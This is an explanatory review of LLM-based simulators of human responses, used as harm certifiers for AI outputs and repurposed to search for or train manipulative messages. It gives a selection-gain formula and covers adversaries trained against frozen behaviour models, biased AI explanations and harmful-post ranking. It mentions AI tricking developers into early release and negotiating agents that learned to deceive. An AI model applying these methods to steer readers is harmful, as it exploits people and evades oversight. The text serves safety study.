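# Models that predict how people respond to text, and their use for manipulation

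## Why certifying text as harmless needs a model of the reader

A reader simulator is a model that takes a text and a description of a reader and predicts the reader's response, such as a change in belief, mood or action. Social scientists build these simulators from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, as a cheap substitute for human participants in surveys and experiments. Simulators could also be used in AI safety, where some researchers propose that an AI system release an output only after a separate procedure has predicted the output's effects and found them acceptable. When the output is text and the procedure relies on a reader simulator, the procedure is a certifier, meaning that it declares a text harmless with a stated bound on the chance of error.

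### Guaranteed safe AI

Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must pass strict certification before anyone may use them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI systems with comparable stakes should meet standards at least as strict, and that testing alone cannot establish that they do. Testers can find examples of bad behaviour, but they cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

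They call their alternative guaranteed safe AI, a family of designs with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system, or a single output, against the specification and produces either a proof of compliance or a bound on the probability of a violation. Either result holds only relative to the world model, so it doesn't cover effects the model omits. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of overstating them.

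A simpler check uses no world model and looks only at the question and the reply. For example, a filter can reject replies that contain a banned phrase, or replies of a certain kind to a certain kind of question. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as verifying a relation between input and output, and contrast it with verifying a relation between input and outcome. Verifying outcomes requires some account of what happens after the reply reaches a person, which is when most of what people mean by harm occurs.

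Their own example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They write that a robust version of that rule would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend in complicated ways on many kinds of facts about the world. They also consider a weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from an opaque system. Measurable proxies for harm can track it well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against them.

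A world model used to certify text must largely model the reader. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that the world model will in many cases have to include human behaviour, and they doubt that anyone can model human behaviour in a way that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They add that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence, which is roughly the kind of system the framework is meant to keep safe. They suggest keeping the model interpretable by representing each person as a set of possible behaviours, though this would make it less precise.

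### The certification condition

The verifier's task can come down to one number. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, treat harm as a yes-or-no event, estimate an upper limit on its probability given a context and a proposed action, and reject the action if the limit is too high. With a text as the action and its reader as the context, the condition for release is:

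P(harm | x, h) ≤ ε

Suppose a chatbot's reply, x, is "You can stop taking blood pressure tablets once your readings are back to normal." The reader, h, is a man of 58 who dislikes his tablets and whose readings are normal only because he takes them. Harm is the event the specification forbids, such as his giving up the tablets within a month without asking a doctor. P is the probability that the simulator assigns to that event, and the vertical bar means "given". The bound, ε, is the largest risk the specification allows, say 1 in 1,000. If the simulator puts the risk at 6%, the certifier rejects the reply. If h is instead a pharmacist who asked for common misconceptions to correct in a leaflet, the same reply may well pass.

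The size of ε is a political choice as well as a technical one. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally decided by collective deliberation. A bound of 1 in 1,000 may look strict for one conversation, but it allows a thousand cases of harm if a million people read the text. A public text also has many kinds of reader, so a certifier that checked only the typical reader would miss people like the man with the tablets.

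An absolute bound on the probability of harm can also rule out replies that add no risk. Suppose the man has a 2% chance of stopping his tablets whatever he reads. A bound of 1 in 1,000 then rules out even a blank reply. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid this by withholding an answer if the predicted log-odds of harm from answering exceed those from abstaining by more than a threshold. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If the reply raises the man's risk from 2% to 6%, the odds roughly triple and the log-odds rise by about 1.1. If his risk is 2% with or without the reply, the log-odds are the same and the reply passes.

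Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that makes a similar comparison. Under their definition, an event harms someone if it leads to a worse outcome than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Here the default might be that the man stays on his tablets, and the different event might be a reply that sent him to his doctor first. Either way, the simulator has to predict how he would respond to texts that nobody sends him.

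The predicted risk may be wrong, so Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider many theories of the world. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' forecasts can hide a correct minority, so the method looks for a theory that is both plausible and alarming. It multiplies each theory's probability given the data by the probability of harm the theory predicts, and picks the theory with the highest product.

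Suppose that under one theory, which has a plausibility of 0.7, people ignore chatbots on medical matters, and the predicted risk is 0.1%. Under a rival theory, which has a plausibility of 0.3, people who dislike a medicine seize on any permission to stop taking it, and the predicted risk is 6%. The average forecast, weighted by plausibility, is about 1.9%. The certifier instead chooses the theory with the largest product of plausibility and risk. The products are 0.0007 and 0.018, so it chooses the second theory and uses the 6% forecast. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations drawn from the same source, the risk under the true theory does not exceed the risk under the theory chosen this way. The proof assumes that the true theory was among the candidates from the start, which is a large assumption when the candidates are theories of how people read.

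### Kinds of reader simulator

The easiest way to make a simulator is to describe a person to an existing LLM and ask for that person's response. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The researcher writes a prompt with characteristics such as age, gender and education, adds the material a participant would see, and asks how this type of person would react. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" as a typical opening.

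The results are better than such a crude method might suggest. Hullman and colleagues review a comparison with 156 published experiments in which LLMs reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, the LLMs also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, and a certifier that made the same error would raise many false alarms.

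The model can also make the opposite mistake of missing unusual readers, which is harder to notice. Anthis and colleagues report that simulated people vary too little. In a game where each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent, LLMs almost always chose 19 or 20, while human choices spread widely around a median of 17. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the answers considerably, and an explicit demographic label can make them more stereotyped. These errors may be tolerable when estimating a survey average, but a certifier has to predict unusual responses accurately because a harmful text may not affect most readers.

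A second approach trains the model on records of what people did. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected data from 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and rewrote every experiment as plain text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available LLM from Meta, to predict only the participants' responses. The training adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, and took about five days on a single graphics processor.

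Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. It predicted these participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. The gain in probability was moderate. Centaur gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, as a geometric average, against about 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also outperformed unmodified Llama on experiments outside its training data, including logical reasoning problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of training.

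Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned how much of Centaur's performance comes from understanding the text. They took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and deleted the instructions, leaving only the record of the participant's choices and results. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. It did so again when they replaced the instructions with a misleading instruction to always press the same key, which a model following instructions would have obeyed. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat the specialised models on two of the four. Liu and Ding suspect that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate responses. They also found that it did significantly better with the original instructions, so the text did contribute, and they do not call the general approach invalid.

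Their result is more worrying for certification than for psychology. A model can forecast a person's next choice from the previous twenty and be right most of the time. But a certifier needs to know what a particular text changes, and a simulator that relies on the reader's past behavior could miss that. Centaur's data are also a poor match for the task. They come mostly from experiments on learning and decision-making, contain little information about individual differences, and largely cover Western, educated and rich populations. Binz and colleagues acknowledge all these limits and plan to add social psychology, among other fields.

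The third approach builds an individual model, which represents one identified person rather than a population or group. Researchers interview someone for an hour or two, put the transcript into the prompt and ask the LLM to answer as that person would. Park and colleagues did this with 1,052 Americans. Anthis and colleagues report that the simulations predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

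None of these methods yet provides the guarantee that the certification condition requires. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the world model on a scale from 0 to 5, and a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect is at Level 1. Hullman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on statistical grounds, arguing that agreement between simulated and human responses in one study cannot rule out systematic error in the next. They recommend combining simulated answers with a sample of real ones, which can remove the bias from estimates of averages under explicit assumptions. This remedy suits research better than certification, because a certifier has to judge a new text before any real person has read it.

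### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment. Much persuasion does none of these things. For example, a doctor who wants a man to keep taking his blood pressure tablets can explain how untreated high blood pressure raises his risk of a stroke. Falsely telling him that his insurer will cancel his cover if he stops is manipulation, even though it serves his health. A message that dwells on his father's stroke is harder to classify, since it may be true and relevant but still persuade him by frightening him.

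All three messages might be equally likely to keep him on the tablets, so a specification that forbids only bad outcomes would allow all three. A specification that forbids manipulation has to refer to how a message works on its reader, and current simulators are least reliable on that point. Anthis and colleagues use the word "alienness" for the tendency of LLMs to match human behaviour on the surface through mechanisms unlike human ones. In personality research, for example, LLMs reproduce the broad patterns well but do worse on individual questions. Even if a simulator correctly predicts what the man will do, its prediction is weak evidence about why he will do it.

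The safety argument that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 covers harm that arises from the predictor itself, not its deliberate misuse by people. But anyone who can run a reader simulator accurate enough to certify texts as harmless can also use it to search for the texts that move readers most, or that exploit a particular reader's weaknesses, often without needing to know why those texts work.

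## How a model that predicts responses becomes a tool for steering them

A certifier and a manipulator can run the same reader simulator and differ only in how they use its output. Let f(x, h) be the probability the simulator assigns to a particular response when reader h reads text x. For the man with the blood pressure tablets, the response might be to stop taking them. The certifier only checks whether f(x, h) stays within the bound ε for one finished text.

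Now suppose that a company sells a herbal remedy and profits when people abandon their tablets. It generates many texts, runs each through the simulator and picks the one with the highest prediction:

send the x that makes f(x, h) largest

The search requires only candidate texts, which an LLM can write cheaply, and a few lines of code to score each text and keep the best. The same search works for any response the simulator predicts, so someone with a general simulator of beliefs and actions could use it to find texts that make people buy, donate or vote. A narrower simulator that returned only a probability of harm would mainly help someone who wanted the harm itself, as the remedy company does here.

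### The selection gain

The selection gain is the extra effect a sender gets by choosing the message a simulator ranks highest instead of picking one at random. It depends on how accurate the simulator is, how much the messages differ and how many of them the sender tries.

Suppose that the true effects of the candidate texts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The simulator's predictions follow a normal distribution too, and they correlate with the true effects at r. If r is 1, the predictions rank the texts perfectly, and if r is 0, they carry no information about which text works better. Now convert each prediction to a standard score, z, which is the number of standard deviations by which it lies above the average prediction. When predictions and effects are jointly normal, the average true effect of a text with score z is:

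E[effect | z] = μ + r × σ × z

If predicted and true effects correlate at r = 0.5, texts with predictions two standard deviations above the mean will have true effects only one standard deviation above the mean on average, and the rest of their high scores is error.

The manipulator draws n candidates independently and sends the one with the highest z. Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for a single draw, about 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten. The chosen text then has an expected effect of μ + r × σ × m(n), and a text picked at random has an expected effect of μ. The difference is the selection gain:

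selection gain = r × σ × m(n)

Suppose the remedy company's texts raise the share of readers who stop taking their tablets by 3 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and r is 0.5. The table shows the gain for three different numbers of candidate texts, with a weaker simulator and a perfect one for comparison.

| Candidates, n | m(n) | Gain if r = 0.25 | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 1 |
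|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points | 6.5 points |

By using a mediocre simulator to choose among 1,000 candidate texts, the company raises the effect of its message from 3 percentage points to 6.2. If a million people read it, about 32,000 more of them stop taking their tablets than if the company had sent a text at random.

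Doubling the simulator's accuracy, r, doubles the gain, but m(n) grows very slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.7 points when r is 0.5. A manipulator whose simulator is half as accurate as a rival's can still catch up by trying more texts. Matching the rival's gain from 10 candidates would take nearly 600, which an LLM can easily write. If σ is close to zero, trying more texts doesn't help, because no candidate is much better than the others.

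The manipulator can also ignore errors of scale. Suppose the simulator gives three texts risks of 6%, 4% and 2%, and a faulty version divides every figure by 100. The manipulator still picks the first text, because dividing all the predictions by the same number changes neither their order nor their standard scores. Adding a constant to every prediction, or making any other change that preserves their order, would also leave the choice the same. But the fault is serious for a certifier with a limit of 0.1%, which would now pass all three texts instead of rejecting them.

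The r in the formula measures how well the simulator ranks different texts for the same readers, and it can be much lower than the simulator's general accuracy suggests. Liu and Ding suspect that Centaur relies partly on people's habits. A simulator that relied on them entirely would give every text the same score, so choosing a text by its score would be no better than choosing at random.

The formula also assumes that candidates are independent draws, but a thousand paraphrases of one message may all have nearly the same effect. A search also favours texts whose effect the simulator overstates, so the top-ranked text tends to have less effect than predicted. If the predictions in the example varied as much as the true effects, the simulator would predict a gain of 6.5 points from 1,000 candidates, twice what the company would get. The gap could be larger if the highest-scoring texts are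 unlike anything in the simulator's training data, because r may be lower among them. On the other hand, a manipulator can go beyond a fixed list by rewriting the best texts and scoring them again, or by training another system to produce texts that score well.

### Earlier statements of the worry

Researchers described this shift from predicting responses to steering them before chatbots came into wide use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines 29 AI research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction, and considers the possible side effects of each. Some involve modelling people. For example, an AI system with a good model of human attention and memory could hand over control when a person is able to take it, and one that can infer people's beliefs could tell a mistake from a deliberate choice.

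But a sufficiently detailed model of a person would also help someone deceive that person, by working backwards from a belief to "what they would need to see or hear" to be convinced of it. Critch and Krueger also say that models of human cognition can be used for manipulation, as when social media platforms model their users to design addictive features. They describe a slower strategy, in which an AI system or an institution learns what people want, satisfies their short-term wishes to earn their trust, and later exploits that trust. They worry most about an AI system that itself manipulates people. Even one that could deceive only a few people might trick its developers into releasing it too early. Critch and Krueger call research on modelling people "dual use", and suggest, among other things, that independent testers might withhold precise human models from developers.

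In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind described a case closer to that of a human manipulator with a reader simulator. They listed 21 risks, including fraud and targeted manipulation. They wrote that someone could train a language model on a person's past writing, use it to predict the person's reactions to different statements, and optimise messages until the model gave the desired response. A political campaign could do this before an election. They compared it to a known attack on neural networks, in which an attacker who can't see inside the target builds a similar network, finds inputs that fool the copy, and tries them on the original. A reader simulator would serve as the copy, with a person as the original.

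Weidinger and colleagues give the "dialogue rollout" as an example of a working technique, taken from a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues of agents that negotiate in natural language. Before replying, the agent simulates complete continuations of the conversation and uses them to choose a message likely to achieve its goal. It can therefore choose a reply that achieves little immediately but prepares for a later one, which a search over single messages would miss. Weidinger and colleagues report that the negotiating agents learned to deceive without being designed to. Still, they classed targeted manipulation as an anticipated risk, one whose likelihood had yet to be established by further analysis.

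### An analogy from drug discovery

An example from drug development shows how little work such a conversion can take. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had software that searched for new medicines and penalised toxicity. When a Swiss arms control conference invited the company to talk about misuse, its staff reversed that one function so that the software rewarded toxicity. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours. The staff said they had used computers to improve health for decades without ever thinking of this possibility.

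The parallel with a certifier is close, since in both cases a prediction built to rule out harm becomes the thing to maximise, but the cases differ in some important ways. Nobody made any of the molecules, so their toxicity remained a prediction, and anyone who wanted to use one would first have to synthesise it. A manipulator can send a message as soon as the search ends. High toxicity is bad whenever someone seeks it as a weapon, whereas a text that strongly affects its readers might be an excellent public health leaflet. Readers can also grow suspicious, compare notes or stop reading, so a simulator's predictions may go out of date in a way that a prediction about a molecule does not.

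### Training an adversary against a frozen model

Researchers have run searches of this kind over persuasive text, but the steps are easiest to follow in an experiment that uses no text. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used the same procedure in three simple computer tasks to steer people's choices by controlling the rewards and cues they saw.

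Dezfouli and colleagues first collected records of people doing the task under ordinary conditions and fitted a recurrent neural network to them. Such a network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, called its internal state. This one read each person's past choices, rewards and cues, and gave a probability for every possible next choice. Training raised the probabilities it gave to the choices people had actually made. They call the trained network the learner model. It was tiny, with between 3 and 10 units depending on the task, according to *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan.

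They then froze the learner model, so that nothing in it could change, and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. On each trial, it chose which rewards or cues the learner model would receive, and it scored points when the learner model did what the researchers wanted. In the first task, they trained versions of the adversary for as many as 900,000 iterations and tested each against the learner model in 2,000 simulated games. They explain that they could not have trained it directly against people, who respond too slowly to provide the very large number of examples the method needs. The learner model provided those examples instead, just as a reader simulator would let a manipulator test a thousand messages without sending any.

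Finally, the trained adversary was tested on new people. In two of the tasks, the frozen learner model kept running during the game. It no longer made choices, but its internal state was updated with each choice the person made, and the adversary used that state as information about how the person was likely to respond next.

### What the adversary achieved in three tasks

In the first task, people chose repeatedly between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right, and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would give a reward. It had to make people prefer one square, the target, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to the choices of 484 people from an earlier study, then recruited 157 new people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for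 small paid tasks. The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards.

Simulated games suggest how the adversary did it. It began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the learner model was consistently choosing the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the learner model didn't see them but they still counted towards the required 25. If the learner model began to choose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. It used a different tactic on learner models that tended to alternate. These would try the other square, get nothing, and return to the target on the next trial, so the adversary assigned a reward to the other square just after they had left it. Nobody programmed these tactics, and the adversary found them only because the learner model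 had learned the habits they exploit.

The second task measured self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common "go" shape but not for the rare "no-go" shape, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it chose the order to cause as many errors as possible. It received no information about the person doing the task, much like someone sending the same text to a whole population. After fitting the learner model to 770 people, Dezfouli and colleagues tested the adversary on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order. The adversary had moved more of the no-go shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip. An extra 2.2 errors in 350 trials is a small effect, though the researchers argue that any significant change is an achievement because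 the task leaves so little to manipulate.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units of money and could send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it had received. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that repaid at random, and fitted a learner model to their investments. They then trained two adversaries on that model. The profit-seeking adversary earned points for whatever money it kept. The fair adversary was scored only in the last round, when it lost points for any gap between the two players' total earnings.

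Both adversaries worked on new people. Against 209 investors, the profit-seeking adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. It started with generous repayments, sometimes returning 75% of a small investment, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Critch and Krueger had warned about this strategy of earning trust and then exploiting it. Against 155 other investors, the fair adversary left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than the random trustee or the profit-seeking adversary. It also made large repayments early on, but used the trust it gained to raise investments to a level at which both players could do well.

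The trust game shows most clearly that the prediction and the purpose are separate parts. The same frozen learner model supported a trustee that exploited people and one that treated them fairly, and only the score differed. An inspector could not have determined from the learner model alone which of the two it would be used for.

### What was lost between the model and people

The adversary in the first task worked better on the learner model than on people. It achieved 76.4% target choices in simulated games and 70% in the experiment. Relative to the 50% baseline, the effect on people was about three quarters of the simulated effect. The trust game showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

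Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from the people in the test. They also discuss a more general problem, covariate shift. They fitted the learner model to ordinary play, but an adversary creates situations that rarely occur there, and the model may predict poorly in those situations. Searching for the highest score makes this worse, because it rewards the adversary for finding the learner model's mistakes as well as people's weaknesses. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit the problem.

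A manipulator could also reduce the model's errors by learning from failures. Dezfouli and colleagues propose that an experimenter test the adversary on people, add their responses to the training data, refit the learner model and repeat. They conjecture that this would often converge on the desired behaviour, but they did not test it. A company that sends messages every day would collect such data anyway.

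An adversary built on the wrong model of the learner lost most of its effect. Dezfouli and colleagues built a second adversary for learners that follow Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually picks the better one. This adversary got Q-learning to make the target choice 73.4% of the time, about as often as the first adversary did with people. When the researchers swapped the adversaries, the one designed for Q-learning reached only 58.1% against the learner model fitted to people, where the right adversary had reached 76.4%. The one designed for people reached 55.2% against the model fitted to Q-learning. Taking 50% as the baseline again, the mismatch removed about 70% of the effect in the first case and nearly 80% in the second.

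Both of these tests used simulated learners, so nobody knows how the mismatched adversary would have done against real people. In the tests, most of the steering power came not from the search itself but from having a good model of the particular learner, which corresponds to a high r in the formula for the selection gain. This matters for certification because the better a simulator predicts how its readers respond to different texts, the more a manipulator gains from getting hold of it.

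An experienced psychologist might have designed an equally effective reward schedule by hand, so beating a 50% baseline doesn't show that a manipulator needs a fitted model. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the task and launched a competition to settle that question. Some teams designed their schedules with quantitative models of choice, and others used qualitative psychological principles. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that the approach based on quantitative models was the most successful. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, a model called CATIE steered choices better than both the psychological strategies and the models based on Q-learning. This result fits the finding that a poor model of the learner is much less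 useful.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes another entry in the competition, designed around people's attraction to patterns. The target option paid out in a regular sequence with growing gaps, and choosing the other option interrupted the sequence. The organisers recruited 3,521 people to test the algorithms, and each person made 100 choices with a single algorithm. A manipulator can evidently start from either an insight about people or a network fitted to their behaviour, and could use a simulator to compare the two.

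### Choosing the explanations that accompany AI advice

The tasks in these experiments are very different from reading. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) came closer by changing the information people saw when they made a judgment. Participants decided whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. An AI system gave them a recommendation and an explanation showing how much each feature of the case, such as age or education, had contributed to it. In two other tasks, they judged whether a passage of text was biased or toxic.

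Li and Yin first recorded how 42 to 80 people per task responded to recommendations and explanations. They then fitted a small neural network to predict each person's final decision from the details of the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

Li and Yin then used this behaviour model to design new explanations. A program started with random values for each feature's contribution and adjusted them in small steps, each time in the direction that the model predicted would make the targeted decision more likely. This is more efficient than scoring a list of candidates because the model shows how to change an explanation as well as how good it is. Li and Yin did not change the recommendation, and they required the new explanation to support it overall so that the two would not visibly conflict. They did not need access to the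 AI system that had made the recommendation.

In the harmful version of the experiment, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions unfair to certain groups, such as women in the income task and Black defendants in the reoffending task. They measured the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates, where a gap of zero would be fair. Compared with two standard methods of explanation, manipulated explanations significantly widened only the false positive gap in the income and reoffending tasks, and only the false negative gap in the bias task. In the toxicity task, the evidence was marginal.

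As in the trust game, the same behaviour models could serve either purpose. For the helpful version, Li and Yin changed the target to the best decision for each case, which they estimated by combining people's independent judgments with the AI system's prediction. They then designed explanations to lead people towards that decision. Accuracy improved significantly in three of the four tasks. It did not improve in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time and had less room to do better.

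People rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones, whatever the manipulation was for. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice it. Participants only rated the explanations, however, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether they could pick out the manipulated ones. Even so, people have little reason to resist a misleading explanation that they trust as much as an honest one.

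The behaviour model for the bias task correctly predicted which of two answers people would give only 65% of the time, but it still changed people's decisions in both versions of the experiment. A certifier with a similar error rate could not show that the risk of harm is at most 1 in 1,000.

### Detecting covert steering

People's behaviour might reveal that someone is steering them even if they do not notice it. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied the choice task and the go/no-go task with networks of only four units, small enough to inspect. It examined the networks' fixed points, which are the states in which a network would settle if the same event kept happening, such as an unrewarded choice of one option.

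Under adversarial rewards, the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option moved from −0.24 to +1.11. This reversal suggests that the adversary had changed how people responded to missing a reward, not only which option they preferred at the time. Based on this result, George and colleagues propose that auditors fit a small network to each user's behaviour log, calculate the fixed point, and investigate if it drifts outside its natural range.

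Two versions of the paper's abstract differ on how far the change extends. One describes adversaries that reshape the whole landscape of a person's decisions. The more cautious one reports that in the choice task only the fixed points for unrewarded choices moved significantly. An auditor who followed the cautious version would have to know in advance which part of behaviour to watch. The method also depends on a long record of similar choices and rewards. A platform may have such a record for its regular users, but it would rarely exist for someone who reads a single persuasive text.

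The same analysis can identify vulnerable people before any steering begins. George and colleagues found that a person's initial fixed points predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The participants who resisted the adversary, about 36% of the total, had started out close to indifferent between the options. George and colleagues present the prediction as a way to protect high-risk users, but a platform that wanted to steer its users could run the same calculation on the same logs to decide whom to target.

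## Choosing and training persuasive messages with simulated audiences

Someone who wants to persuade people can use a simulated audience to choose among existing messages or to train a language model to write more persuasive ones. Researchers can check these choices against experiments that measured the messages' effects on people. Training can produce messages that nobody would have proposed, but most studies of this training have measured success only on other language models.

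### Predicting the results of survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published a large test of simulated audiences in *Nature* in 2026. They assembled 70 preregistered US survey experiments, with 119,330 participants in nationally representative samples. In such experiments, some participants typically read a message while others read a different one or none, and the message's effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. The 70 experiments contained 469 effects.

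To predict a message's effect, the researchers gave GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, descriptions of hypothetical Americans along with the message and the survey questions, and asked how these people would respond. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions. For example, if simulated readers of a leaflet rated their willingness to get a vaccine at 62 out of 100, and those who read nothing rated theirs at 58, the predicted effect is 4 points.

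The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, in an article on the study, adds that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. The correlations stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that it was not just recalling results it had read during training. The correlations were also high for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run in private.

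GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. According to Bickley, its estimates were about twice as big as the real results. An error of scale like this doesn't affect which message looks best, so a campaign that expects to gain four points may gain only two, but it would still choose the same message.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the method on 15 megastudies, which contained 606 effects. A megastudy compares many interventions side by side, usually on the same outcome. The correlations were lower here, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies are closer to the task of a manipulator who has already picked an attitude and wants the best text for changing it. Across 70 separate experiments, a simulator can score well partly by recognising that some attitudes are easier to change than others, which doesn't help this manipulator. The r in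 the formula for the selection gain is the correlation for texts that target the same attitude.

GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. But in a 2024 preprint of the study, its predictions of how an effect would differ between groups correlated only weakly with the measured differences. The two findings are compatible. If a message raises support for a policy by about 3 points in every group, a simulator that predicts 3 points for everyone will be accurate in each group, but a campaign can't use it to choose which group to send the message to. On this evidence, GPT-4 is better at finding one message for a whole population than at matching messages to groups.

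Further training on experimental data can improve such simulators. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, and trained LLMs to predict each participant's answers. In studies the models had never seen, the best one matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better than before this training. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that simulated answers can sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to replace a survey, but a smaller one for a company that sends hundreds of messages and profits whenever its choices are better than random on average.

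### Finding the most harmful posts

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether someone who wanted to do harm could use GPT-4 as a simulator to identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intentions to get a COVID vaccine. GPT-4 might refuse to write an anti-vaccination message, but a manipulator who already has a collection of posts only needs to know which ones work best.

In the preprint's test, GPT-4's predictions of how vaccine-related Facebook posts would affect people correlated with the measured effects at r = 0.49. The five posts it ranked as most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 points.

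That correlation is almost the same as the r of 0.5 in the herbal remedy example. If the formula's assumptions hold, a manipulator who relied on GPT-4's ranking would get about half the selection gain of one who knew every post's true effect. However, the 2.77 points are the full effect of the chosen posts, not just the selection gain. If a post picked at random also lowers intentions, the gain from using GPT-4's ranking is smaller than 2.77 points.

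This evidence is stronger than most in this area because the effect was measured on people rather than on another simulation. But it covers only posts that already existed. Nobody used GPT-4's ranking to choose new posts and then showed them to new readers.

The same ranking could help a social media platform protect its users. A platform that can't check every post about vaccines could send the ones with the worst predicted effects to its moderators first. It would run the same model on the same posts as the manipulator, and wouldn't need a more accurate simulator. Bickley concludes that safeguards may have to cover requests to rank, optimise or target harmful persuasion as well as requests to write it.

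### Training a model against a simulated reader

A manipulator who searches a list of messages can do no better than the best one on it. Training changes how a model writes, which raises the mean effect of its messages (μ in the formula). The manipulator can still generate many messages from the trained model and choose the best.

Researchers keep the simulated reader fixed, have another model write messages to it, and train that model to produce more messages like the ones that persuaded the reader. Dezfouli and colleagues used a similar procedure for simple choice tasks.

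*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its version on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how to influence people by deciding what information to reveal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a remedy works and will buy it at 50% or more. If the seller reveals the truth, the reader buys 30% of the time. The seller could instead commission a test that is always positive when the remedy works and is positive in three out of seven cases when it doesn't. The test is then positive 60% of the time, and a positive result means a 50% chance that the remedy works, so the reader buys 60% of the time. The seller hasn't lied, because the reader knows how the test works.

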